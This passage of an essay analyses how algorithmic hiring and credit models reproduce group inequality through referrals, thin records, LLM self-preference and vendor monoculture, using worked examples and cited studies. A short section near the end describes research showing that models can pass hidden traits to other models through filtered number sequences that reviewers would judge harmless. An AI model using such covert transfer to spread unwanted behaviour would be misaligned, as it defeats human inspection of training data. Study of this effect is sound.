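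The firm also benefits, because about 200 of its 250 new workers will still be there after a year, compared with about 175 if it had drawn names at random from the 500 able applicants. If it deleted the referral column, it would keep about 25 fewer workers and the impact ratio would rise to about 1, provided that no other feature, such as a shared former employer, revealed who had a friend on the staff. It might do better to assign every newcomer an experienced colleague. If that raised everyone's chance of staying to 80%, a referral would no longer predict who stays, and the firm could ignore it without keeping fewer workers.

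How long the gap lasts depends on whom people recommend. If the new workers also recommend only members of their own group, next year's referrals will again divide 200 to 50. But if one recommendation in five crosses the boundary, and the latest intake always does the recommending, the gap shrinks quickly:

| Intake | A hired | B hired | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 50 | 0.25 |
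| Second | 170 | 80 | 0.47 |
| Third | 152 | 98 | 0.64 |
| Fourth | 141 | 109 | 0.77 |

So this kind of hoarding lasts only if the boundary is tight or something outside the firm keeps renewing A's advantage.

The example is invented, but its elements are common. *Organizational perspectives on digital labor market intermediaries* (McDonald, Damarin and Membrez-Weiler, 2023), a review of research on online hiring tools, reports that personal contacts remain important in finding work. It also reports that recruiters for better-paid specialist jobs often search LinkedIn for people who already have jobs and invite them to apply, using a subscription that lets them message strangers, while many other applicants apply through crowded job sites.

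Xiao (2025) argues in *Secondary Bounded Rationality* that hiring systems treat referral counts and elite credentials as signs of merit. Xiao also argues that predicting how long employees will stay could put women at a disadvantage even if the data were unbiased, because women on average leave jobs more often. The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own, so it cannot show how large such effects are.

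### Models that look for more of the same

Referrals give insiders an advantage that affects their work. A model can also favour people who resemble the current staff in ways that are irrelevant to the job. Some vendors, including pymetrics, have built their assessments on a client's current employees. The label "works here" is accurate for all of them, but it also reflects whom the client hired in the past.

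Suppose 60% of A people and 20% of B people belong to a sports club, and that membership has nothing to do with ability. The call centre's 250 workers then include 120 members from A and 10 from B, or 52% of the staff. Of the 1,000 applicants, 400 (40%) are members. A model that learns to tell staff from applicants will score members higher, which favours A because membership is three times as common there.

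Fair representation solves this problem. If the firm reweights its records so that A and B workers count equally, the share of club members among the staff falls to 40%, the same as among applicants, so the model would not learn to favour them. This form of hoarding would not survive the ideal data fix, though it would if club members helped one another at work, because membership would then act like a referral.

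Bias in the recruiter who reads the model's recommendations is harder to correct than bias in the training data. According to McDonald and colleagues, people who evaluate candidates often favour those who are socially similar to them, and some search social media for valued pastimes such as skiing. Correcting the training data does not stop a recruiter from preferring a fellow skier among the candidates the model recommends.

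### People without a record

An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, and a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Engineers can't solve it by correcting false labels, because the people a firm rejected have no labels.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe three ways of building a hiring model despite this gap. A vendor can predict the recruiter's decision, which exists for every applicant, or count everyone the recruiter rejected as a failure. Both approaches treat past exclusion as evidence against the people excluded. The vendor can also train only on people who got an interview, which keeps the labels accurate but leaves the model with little data on applicants unlike those recruiters used to choose.

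Li and colleagues used the third approach on 88,666 applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The company rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about a tenth of its interviews led to a hire. The model's inputs included education, work history and whether the applicant had a referral.

They compared two models. One did what most commercial screening software does and chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other also gave credit for uncertainty:

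score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants whose features are rare in the training data. In full it is

bonus = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

where *x* is the list of the applicant's features, x̄ is the average list, and *V* measures how much the features vary across all the past files, growing as files accumulate. Multiplying by 1.96 makes the score a statistically optimistic estimate, near the top of the range that the data allow.

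A single yes-or-no trait shows how the bonus works. If a share *p* of *n* past files has the trait, the bonus for an applicant who also has it is √[(1 − p)/(np)]. With invented numbers, it shrinks as the firm interviews more such people:

| Past files with the trait | Bonus | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 2,500 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 100 of 2,575 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 400 of 2,875 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

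At first, an unfamiliar applicant with a predicted chance of 20% could outrank a familiar one with 50%. Once the firm has seen 400 people similar to the unfamiliar applicant, that applicant would need a much higher predicted chance to outrank the familiar one.

Li and colleagues trained both models on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then used the models to select from the nearly 40,000 applications that arrived from January 2018 to April 2019. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added new outcomes and retrained the models.

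| | Human recruiters | Ordinary prediction | Prediction plus exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Ordinary prediction was much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but it cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews by more than half. Exploration more than doubled that share and still found many more successful candidates than the recruiters had. It was five percentage points less accurate than ordinary prediction because it selected people for interviews partly to learn about them.

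When Li and colleagues withheld race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, it still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had. An uncommon combination of education and experience was enough for an applicant to receive a bonus.

The hiring rates are estimates, because recruiters never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from those of similar applicants who were interviewed. This would overstate the models' performance if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that were not in the data. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, which let the researchers check for this. Applicants who got past strict screeners did no better afterwards than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners were not detecting quality beyond what the data recorded.

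A live test might also have produced a smaller increase in diversity. The models could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre graduates for interview when the company interviewed only five. With only five outcomes to learn from, its estimates stay uncertain for longer, so it keeps selecting theatre graduates to gather more data.

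Using "hired" as the label weakens the test of Tilly's theory, because it records the judgement of the company's interviewers, who may have been prejudiced. The ordinary model's results therefore do not show what would happen with true labels. The comparison still shows that two models given the same starting data can treat minority applicants very differently, depending on whether the organisation is willing to find out about applicants it knows little about.

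Exploration does not guarantee those applicants a lasting share of interviews. The bonus shrinks as records accumulate, and if the new people prove weaker, the model will choose fewer of them. But a temporary change can have lasting effects when people were excluded because little was known about them. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which temporary affirmative action led to persistent gains in minority representation.

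### Thin credit files

In lending, a lack of records can sustain itself. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined the anonymised credit reports of 50 million American consumers with data on their homes, mortgages and social characteristics. They asked how well a widely used credit score, measured when someone applied for a mortgage, predicted whether that person would later default. For rejected applicants, they looked at defaults on other debts, such as car loans.

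The score was 7 to 9% less accurate for minority and low-income applicants on a standard measure. Training a separate model for each group, or giving the disadvantaged group more weight, barely helped. About half of the difference came from limited information in the credit files, some of which covered only a few loans, a few years or one kind of borrowing. Blattner and Nelson think the rest may reflect differences in how lenders report defaults and in how predictable people's finances are.

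Like the entry test that predicted ability less well for B applicants, a noisy credit score can harm a good borrower without being too low on average. If true creditworthiness and noise both follow normal distributions,

lender's estimate = average + weight × (score − average)

weight = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. Suppose it is 0.5 for group A and 1.1 for group B, while true creditworthiness has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Squaring these standard deviations to get the variances gives weights of 0.80 for A and 0.45 for B. An A applicant and a B applicant who both score 1.5 above the average then get estimates of 1.20 and 0.68 above it. If the lender requires an estimate of at least 1 above the average, it approves the A applicant and refuses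 the B applicant.

In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates roughly in half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people it had been inefficient to refuse. These results are simulated, and the model leaves out interest rates and competition between lenders.

The refused applicant cannot build up a record of repaying a mortgage, so the next lender also sees a thin file. Blattner and Nelson call this persistence "credit score hysteresis". Similarly, B workers who were never hired at the call centre cannot recommend anyone. But existing borrowers do nothing to keep others out, so the mortgage case lacks the network that Tilly's definition requires.

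Thin files also show that the ideal data fix is ambiguous, since it assumes that every group is fairly represented. If this means an equal number of files, the gap in credit can remain, because a file with one loan gives little information, however many such files there are. If it means equally informative files, the part of the gap caused by thin files disappears. Cleaning the old files can't add the missing information, though. Someone has to lend to people with thin files and see whether they repay, or find another accurate record of their finances.

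### What insiders know about the screen

People can also gain an advantage by knowing what a screening system rewards. One measurable case is hiring, where applicants use language models to write résumés and employers use them to judge those résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether the models prefer their own writing.

The study used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. For each résumé, several language models wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the document and were instructed to keep it to a typical length. A model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person's career. Since both described the same candidate, a consistent preference could come only from the writing.

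The models chose their own versions much more often than human ones. The bias, measured as the chance that a model picks its own version minus the chance that it picks the other, ranged from 67% to 82% across the main models after controlling for writing quality. A model with a bias of 82% picks its own version 91% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

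Whether this amounts to hoarding depends on how widely people know about it. Suppose call centre workers tell their friends which model the firm uses, so that 200 A applicants and 50 B applicants know. Everyone else writes without help and has a 30% chance of making the shortlist. At the top of the range Xu and colleagues found, knowing the model raises this chance to 48%. The firm would then shortlist about 37% of A applicants and 32% of B applicants, an impact ratio of about 0.85. The same pattern of friendships produced a ratio of 0.25 when referrals decided who got the job.

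The secret may also soon lose much of its value. Xu and colleagues found less consistent results when a model compared its own writing with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own writing by 69% over one rival's and 28% over another's, while GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3-70B showed no consistent preference for their own. If the evaluator behaves like GPT-4o or LLaMA, any good writing tool might work as well, and applicants can easily buy one. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the size of the effect may have changed.

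Cleaning the firm's own files would not remove this bias, but Xu and colleagues reduced it by 17 to 63% in relative terms, either by instructing the evaluator to ignore where a résumé came from or by combining its votes with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing.

Some employers have tried to avoid the résumé by using hiring games, which assess applicants through tasks that look like video games. In *Animating Inequality*, Rivera, Oladosu and Taheri (2026) studied these games at elite professional service firms, using qualitative evidence from vendors, executives and candidates. Developers and employers saw the games as a way to widen opportunity, and the games did allow more people to apply. Rivera and colleagues conclude that the games also preserved important advantages for historically dominant groups. They attribute this to four features, which they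 call abstraction, essentialism, explicit reproduction and curated opacity.

Opacity bears most directly on hoarding. If a firm controls what candidates can learn about a test, a friend who has already passed it becomes more useful. But secrecy can also reduce hoarding, because insiders have nothing to pass on about a test that nobody can prepare for. The effect depends on whether the information leaks, and to whom. Qualitative evidence of this kind can identify such processes, but it cannot measure how much difference the games make compared with a résumé screen.

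### Hoarding without anyone keeping others out

In these cases nobody needs to dislike outsiders or plan to exclude them. Souto-Maior (2023) takes this further in *Hoarding without hoarders*, a sociological simulation of an American high school in which 500 students compete for 100 places on an advanced course. Half the students are Black, half are White, and all are equally qualified. Students are either upper-class or lower-class, and Black students are half as likely as White students to be upper-class. On average, 76% of a student's social ties are with people of the same race.

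To get a place in the course, a student needs to know how the system works, for example which earlier courses to take. At the start, only upper-class students know this. At each step, everyone who knows tells one friend who does not, and the school admits informed students until the course is full. In the basic version, parents cannot influence the school, and people share information just as readily with friends of another race.

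As a simplified example, suppose 20 of the 250 White students and 10 of the 250 Black students know about the places at the start. If 76% of conversations are within the same race, about 18 more White students and 12 more Black students hear in the next step, or 7.7% of lower-class White students and 5.2% of lower-class Black students. White students learn sooner because more of their friends already know, and the places run out before everyone has heard.

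Souto-Maior measured hoarding as the difference in the odds of admission between lower-class White and lower-class Black students, since neither group started with any advantage of its own. The odds were higher for White students on average, even without favouritism or pressure from parents. In this version, the gap disappeared if either the class difference or the tendency to have friends of the same race was absent.

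In further versions, Souto-Maior let people favour friends of their own race or let parents influence the school. Neither change produced a gap without a class difference between the races. He concludes that this class difference is the one necessary condition, and that accounts emphasising White parents' behaviour leave it out.

That conclusion depends partly on how he built the model. Only upper-class students start with information, and the penalty that Black families face when they press the school is proportional to the class difference. Without a class difference, there is nothing to share unequally and no racial penalty, so neither mechanism could have produced a gap. A model in which schools responded less to Black parents of every class could have produced a different result. The finding that a gap can arise without favouritism is more robust because it does not rely on that penalty.

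### Whether hoarding needs exclusion

Souto-Maior's result raises the question of what counts as opportunity hoarding. The published version, *Hoarding without hoarders* (2026), distinguishes two common interpretations. What it calls the group-disparity interpretation defines hoarding by the unequal outcome a process generates. A stricter interpretation also requires that people keep others away from the resource.

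Tilly's wording favours the stricter view. His hoarders "sequester" a resource and develop beliefs and practices that keep it under the network's control. Students who tell a friend of any race how to get onto a course do not sequester anything. Tilly required exclusion, but apparently not an intention to exclude, since the weak functionalism he accepted does not require full awareness. Relatives in Mamaroneck could have shut other workers out of gardening simply by offering jobs to one another.

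Automated decisions complicate this because the organisation can do the excluding. Call centre workers who recommend their friends only give them an advantage. The firm turns that advantage into a monopoly when it fills every place from the top of a list that puts referred applicants first, although neither the workers nor the firm set out to reserve the jobs for A. This fits Tilly's definition if the network and the firm count as one arrangement, but not if the network's members must do the excluding themselves.

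Credit files fit only the looser interpretation. People with long records get better treatment but have no influence over who else acquires one. Calling this hoarding would extend the term to almost any advantage that reproduces itself and make Tilly's theory harder to test. Thin files produce the same result as hoarding, but without its characteristic social process.

The definition of hoarding affects which remedies come to mind. If hoarding means exclusionary conduct, an organisation might forbid staff from favouring their friends. Souto-Maior's model suggests that this would not be enough, and he recommends making inside information matter less, for example by changing how schools assign places. A school that considered every qualified student automatically would remove the advantage of knowing how to apply. Rivera (2026) goes further in *Stratification by Design*, arguing that fairness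 requires lower stakes as well as less biased measures of merit. In Tilly's terms, lower stakes would make the resource less valuable and so less worth hoarding.

### Which new data would help

Deleting records does little to reduce opportunity hoarding and can make it worse. Removing the files of successful A workers gives the call centre no information about B applicants, and shortening a person's credit file makes that person harder to assess. Adding copied or artificial files does not help either.

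The useful additions to the data are new observations. A lender can give small loans to some applicants whom its model would refuse, or use reliable records of rent payments if these turn out to predict repayment. An employer can interview people with unfamiliar backgrounds. The new records reduce uncertainty about individuals, some of whom will prove better than the old model predicted. However, an unsuccessful interview wastes an afternoon, and a default loses the lender money and damages the borrower's credit record.

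If referred workers really are more likely to stay, collecting data on other workers will not remove that advantage. Suppose the call centre reserves 25 of its 250 places for able applicants without referrals and chooses them at random. On average, it will hire five from A and 20 from B. After a year, its records will show that these workers have a 60% chance of staying, compared with 80% for referred workers. The model's predictions were accurate, so it will continue to rank referred applicants higher. Its predictions would change only if the firm also gave workers without referrals the help that referred workers get from their friends.

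The reserved places still narrow the gap, but not by changing what the model learns. With the other 225 places going to referred applicants, the firm now hires 185 people from A and 65 from B, which raises the impact ratio from 0.25 to 0.35. Next year those 65 B workers can recommend 65 friends instead of 50. If the firm reserves 25 places again, the ratio rises to about 0.45. Reserving the places leads to about five extra departures in the first year.

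## Emulation and the copying of systems between organisations

Emulation, the third of Tilly's mechanisms, would occur if a second call centre opened in another town and bought the first one's hiring system instead of building its own. The system ranks referred applicants first because referred workers really did stay longer at the first firm. The second firm would then rank them first too, without having checked whether they stay longer there.

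Copying makes inequality durable because it takes little effort, and because an arrangement that exists everywhere looks inevitable and so meets less resistance. Tilly explained that copying works partly because distinctions such as gender have accumulated practices and shared understandings that people can bring into a new setting.

Software makes copying even cheaper, since an extra copy costs the vendor almost nothing and the buyer needs no engineers or past records. *Algorithmic Pluralism* notes that few organisations have the resources to build their own systems. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues report that by May 2023 more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

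The point that an arrangement seems inevitable when people see it everywhere applies less easily to automated decisions. Applicants seldom know which model scored them, so someone with ten rejections may blame their own shortcomings and never suspect that the same system made all ten decisions. A person who blames themselves also has little reason to protest, even though they can't see how widely the system is used.

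### What one organisation copies from another

The second call centre could copy the finished model, the target and cut-off, or the procedure around them. Cleaner data would help in only some of these cases.

A trained model retains what it learned from the first firm's records. If managers there had marked able B workers as "poor", the second firm would turn away able B applicants even if its own managers had always been fair. Correcting the second firm's files would not change the model, because it was not trained on them. Someone would have to correct the first firm's files, retrain the model and send out the new version.

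The second firm might instead train a model on its own accurate records but copy the first firm's target and cut-off. If both firms define a good worker as one who is rarely late, both will put people with long commutes at a disadvantage. If both interview only the top few per cent, a small difference in average scores between groups will become a large difference in interview rates at both firms, and correcting the labels would change neither effect.

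The procedure includes the entry test, the instructions to recruiters and the rule that nobody reads files below the cut-off. Two firms with different models can still reject the same people if both models score the same test.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.4 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 1 in 9,500. If all ten use one model and one cut-off, it is 40%. Intermediate cases depend on how many separate models there are:

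| Separate models | Employers using each | Applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | About 1 in 9,500 |
| 5 | 2 | 1% |
| 2 | 5 | 16% |
| 1 | 10 | 40% |

Complete independence is unrealistic, because some applicants really are weaker and separate assessors will often agree about them. The true figure for ten separate models would therefore be higher than 1 in 9,500.

Copying also changes the effect of a gap between groups. Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of A applicants and 50% of B applicants. The impact ratio at each is 50% divided by 60%, or 0.83, which passes the four-fifths test. If the employers decided independently, all ten would reject only 1 in 9,500 A applicants and 1 in 1,000 B applicants, so nearly everyone in both groups would get a recommendation somewhere. If they shared one model, 40% of A applicants and 50% of B applicants would get none. The gap at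 each employer is the same in both cases, but with a shared model B applicants can't make up for it by applying elsewhere.

### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues studied this kind of copying in real hiring, using records from the vendor pymetrics of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, in industries from finance to warehousing.

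Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The client influences the model mainly by choosing those employees. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the study a score below 0.5 counts as "do not recommend". On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants.

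Most pymetrics clients shared a procedure rather than a finished model. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days. It also used 42 models for positions at more than one company, so a person who applied to two companies for positions that shared a model got the same score at both.

The vendor tried to remove bias from every model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company's own analysis, which pooled all applications, found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data, but a different one when they tested each position separately:

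| Applicants | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to the highest rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

A position counted as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will produce some failures by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits false positives. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would have been 17.6%. If Black and Asian applicants to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the rate of the most favoured group, 11,513 more Black applications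 and 29,320 more Asian ones would have received a recommendation.

Pooling hides such gaps because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose one client's model recommends 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, another's recommends 40% from A and 60% from B, and each client receives the same number of applicants from each group. Both models have an impact ratio of 0.67, but the pooled ratio is 1. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the guidelines exist to detect discrimination by a single employer, so auditors should apply them to one position at a time.

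The study does not establish why models that the vendor had adjusted for fairness still failed. One possible reason is that the applicants for a given job differed from the people on whom the vendor had tested the model, as happened with Amsterdam's welfare model. The training data are also far from the ideal data fix, because a client's current employees reflect its past hiring. Representing every group fairly might therefore shrink the racial gaps.

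### Rejection by every employer

The researchers also asked whether the same people kept being turned down. The observed rate is the share of applicants who got no recommendation from any of the positions they applied to. For comparison, they calculated the rate they would expect if the positions made independent decisions:

expected rate for one applicant = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

Here *k* is the number of positions the person applied to, s₁ is the share of all applicants to the first position who were recommended for it, s₂ is the share for the second, and so on. If someone applied to three positions for which 50%, 60% and 70% of applicants were recommended, their expected rate would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. The independence baseline is the average of this rate over all applicants.

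Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the overall average, about 3% would have got none. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. The study's own baseline uses the actual positions, which may have been more selective than average, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications. The evidence is thinner for people who applied often, because only 522 applicants sent exactly ten applications, and 4% of them is about 20 people.

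Bommasani and colleagues then ran the same test on the largest field experiment on US hiring. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies between October 2019 and April 2021. A statistical test could not distinguish the baseline's predictions from the results. Among invented applicants who had made 15 applications, for instance, the baseline predicted that 1.6% would hear from nobody, and 1.9% did. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that repeated rejection beyond chance may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic assessment.

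The comparison is imperfect because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing apart from the traits under study, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Ten recruiters working separately, without shared software, would agree about a weak applicant more often than the formula predicts. Some of the excess at pymetrics may therefore reflect real differences between applicants, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. A better comparison would send the same real applicants to several unrelated vendors.

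Stored results are a more certain source of repeated error. If a phone call interrupts someone during the games and they score poorly, the result counts against them at every client for 330 days. Perfect labels for the 50 employees would not correct this error, but a second attempt at the games might.

To see whether rejected people had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with every applicable model. They got results for 939 people and 495 models, and every person was recommended by at least 52 models. A more realistic version limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had actually faced. In that version, people needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

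About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the racial analysis leaves out any position with fewer than 30 applicants who did. The researchers think their adverse impact figures are too low as a result. They could not see what employers did next, so they assumed that "do not recommend" meant rejection. Games may also work differently from résumé screening. Adverse impact does not by itself make a procedure illegal. The field experiment found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions, so older hiring methods were not obviously fairer, although the measures differ.

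Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers on the study covered in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), said that when one vendor dominates a sector, the vendor's quirks and shortcomings can appear throughout it. The study reports repeated rejection for all applicants together, not by race. It therefore shows that a shared procedure can affect the same person at several employers, but not that this widens gaps between groups.

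### Why firms copy even when it makes hiring worse

Organisations can also have reasons other than low cost to copy a system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms can have good reason to adopt the same algorithm even if they would all do better without it.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm. The evaluators make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate who remains on its list.

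An invented case shows how this can go wrong. One of three candidates is outstanding, and the other two are equally ordinary. A firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first two thirds of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to rank them second or third. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, averaged over going first and going second:

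| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each has a 45.0% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 45.8% if both rely on their own evaluators. When the algorithm ranks that candidate last, both firms miss them. With separate evaluators, the second firm can still hire the candidate if the first one misses them.

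Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm leads to this result if two conditions hold. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the runner-up on that list. The other is that a firm that hires second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow everyone down.

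The loss in the invented case is small, and later work suggests that it often will be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), total welfare can improve greatly if firms use a shared ranking strategically rather than all interviewing the top-ranked candidates.

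These results concern the quality of the people hired, not their race or sex, but they help explain how an unequal arrangement could spread. If the algorithm also ranked B candidates too low, a firm might still adopt it for its accuracy, and the gap would spread with it. The gap would not have to be useful to the vendor or the firm, whereas in Tilly's account of exploitation an organisation adopts a categorical division because it is useful.

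### When uniform error wrongs people

Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a shared system can wrong the people it excludes. *Algorithmic Pluralism* summarises their view as being that systemic exclusion is unfair to those people even if the system is accurate overall. An applicant whom one employer mistakenly rejects loses one opportunity, but if every employer makes the same mistake, it can shut the applicant out of a whole occupation. The excluded people need not belong to one race or sex, so this complaint covers cases that Tilly's theory does not.

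Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make the strongest reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves the same number of people without jobs as separate algorithms would. Suppose the ten employers have 60 places each and the same 1,000 people apply to all of them. Then 600 get jobs and 400 do not, however many models the employers use. Under a shared ranking, a person rejected by one employer can still be hired by the next, which chooses from the people who remain.

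Creel has since also argued that people excluded by a shared screen could reasonably object to it if an alternative would exclude fewer people without much added burden. Creel's preferred alternative is for firms to add some randomness to their screening. Hedden and Raghavan answer that passing a screen is of little use to someone who still does not get the job.

Their reply means that the calculation with ten employers describes recommendations and perhaps interviews, but not how many people end up in work. The calculation applies better to decisions with no fixed number of places. For example, if ten lenders use the same credit score and cut-off, they may refuse the same borrowers and lend less.

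Even when the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm can change who gets them. Hedden and Raghavan show that the effect depends on which algorithms are available. If every algorithm ranks all members of one group or another at the bottom, employers that share one are sure to exclude a whole group, while employers that use different ones might not. If no algorithm does this, sharing one cannot exclude a whole group, but using different ones still could, through an unlucky combination of rankings. They conclude that neither arrangement is clearly riskier. But their test is whether a group loses every job, and Tilly's theory also covers groups that get fewer or worse jobs.

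### Models that agree without sharing a vendor

Firms that buy systems from different companies may still make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did accurate models from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, although some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

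Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 language models, 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, since the measure does not account for fit.

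The results changed when each of 30 firms could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers. With one shared model, the successful applicants got more offers and ended up at firms they preferred. Sending many applications also helped less. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. If people with more money or free time can apply to more places, a shared model reduces their advantage.

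Newer evidence links agreement between models to gaps between groups. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten language models pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, varying the race, sex and age of one candidate in each pair. They tested each model before and after post-training, the additional training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person more than half the time. If the models had chosen at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded by this measure.

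| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Systemically excluded, all candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Lowest rate for any combination of race, sex and age | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Highest rate | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Most of the increase came from greater agreement about skills and experience, which is what an employer would want. But post-training also lowered the callback rate of older candidates by 3.6 percentage points on average, with declines in eight of the ten models. Afterwards, the models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones. The models tended to favour Black and female candidates, so they were not simply repeating familiar patterns of hiring discrimination.

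Bone and colleagues used medium-sized models and short profiles instead of full résumés, so the rates may differ in real hiring. It is also debatable whether this is emulation. The developers trained separate models on overlapping data with similar methods and, as far as the study shows, did not copy an arrangement from one another. The effect is much like that of copying, because an older applicant may face the same disadvantage at unconnected firms. The researchers could examine the stages of post-training in only one family of models, where the age bias arose when the developers trained the model on examples of good answers. Changing those examples might therefore close the gap.

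### Copying from model to model

A trait can also pass between models through data that appear harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model to favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model on them. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Undesirable behaviour could pass between models in the same way.

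This worked when both models started from the same base model and generally failed when they did not. Models that share a base begin with the same internal numbers, so adjusting one to imitate any output of the other tends to make it more like the other overall. Models with different bases lack this shared starting point.

The second call centre might train a small model on outputs from the first firm's model. If both models were built on the same base model, an unwanted preference might pass between them even if an engineer read every training record and found nothing wrong. The owl experiment does not show that this happens with preferences between groups of applicants. Such a transfer would also not be emulation in Tilly's sense. He classed his four mechanisms as relational, meaning that they change the connections between people or groups, and here only the numbers inside a model change.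 The transfer resembles emulation in that the recipient acquires a pattern without the circumstances that first produced it.

### Copying a repair

Copying can spread a correction as easily as it spreads a fault. When the manufacturer of the health-care model that predicted cost changes the model's target, every hospital that installs the new version benefits. If each hospital had built its own model, somebody would have had to find and correct the same fault at each one.

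Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because the results follow directly from one ranking. When firms use different algorithms, the results also depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. The pymetrics study supports this in part. A single agreement with one vendor gave the researchers data on 156 employers, and they could rerun the models on the same people, which nobody can do with 156 sets of human recruiters.

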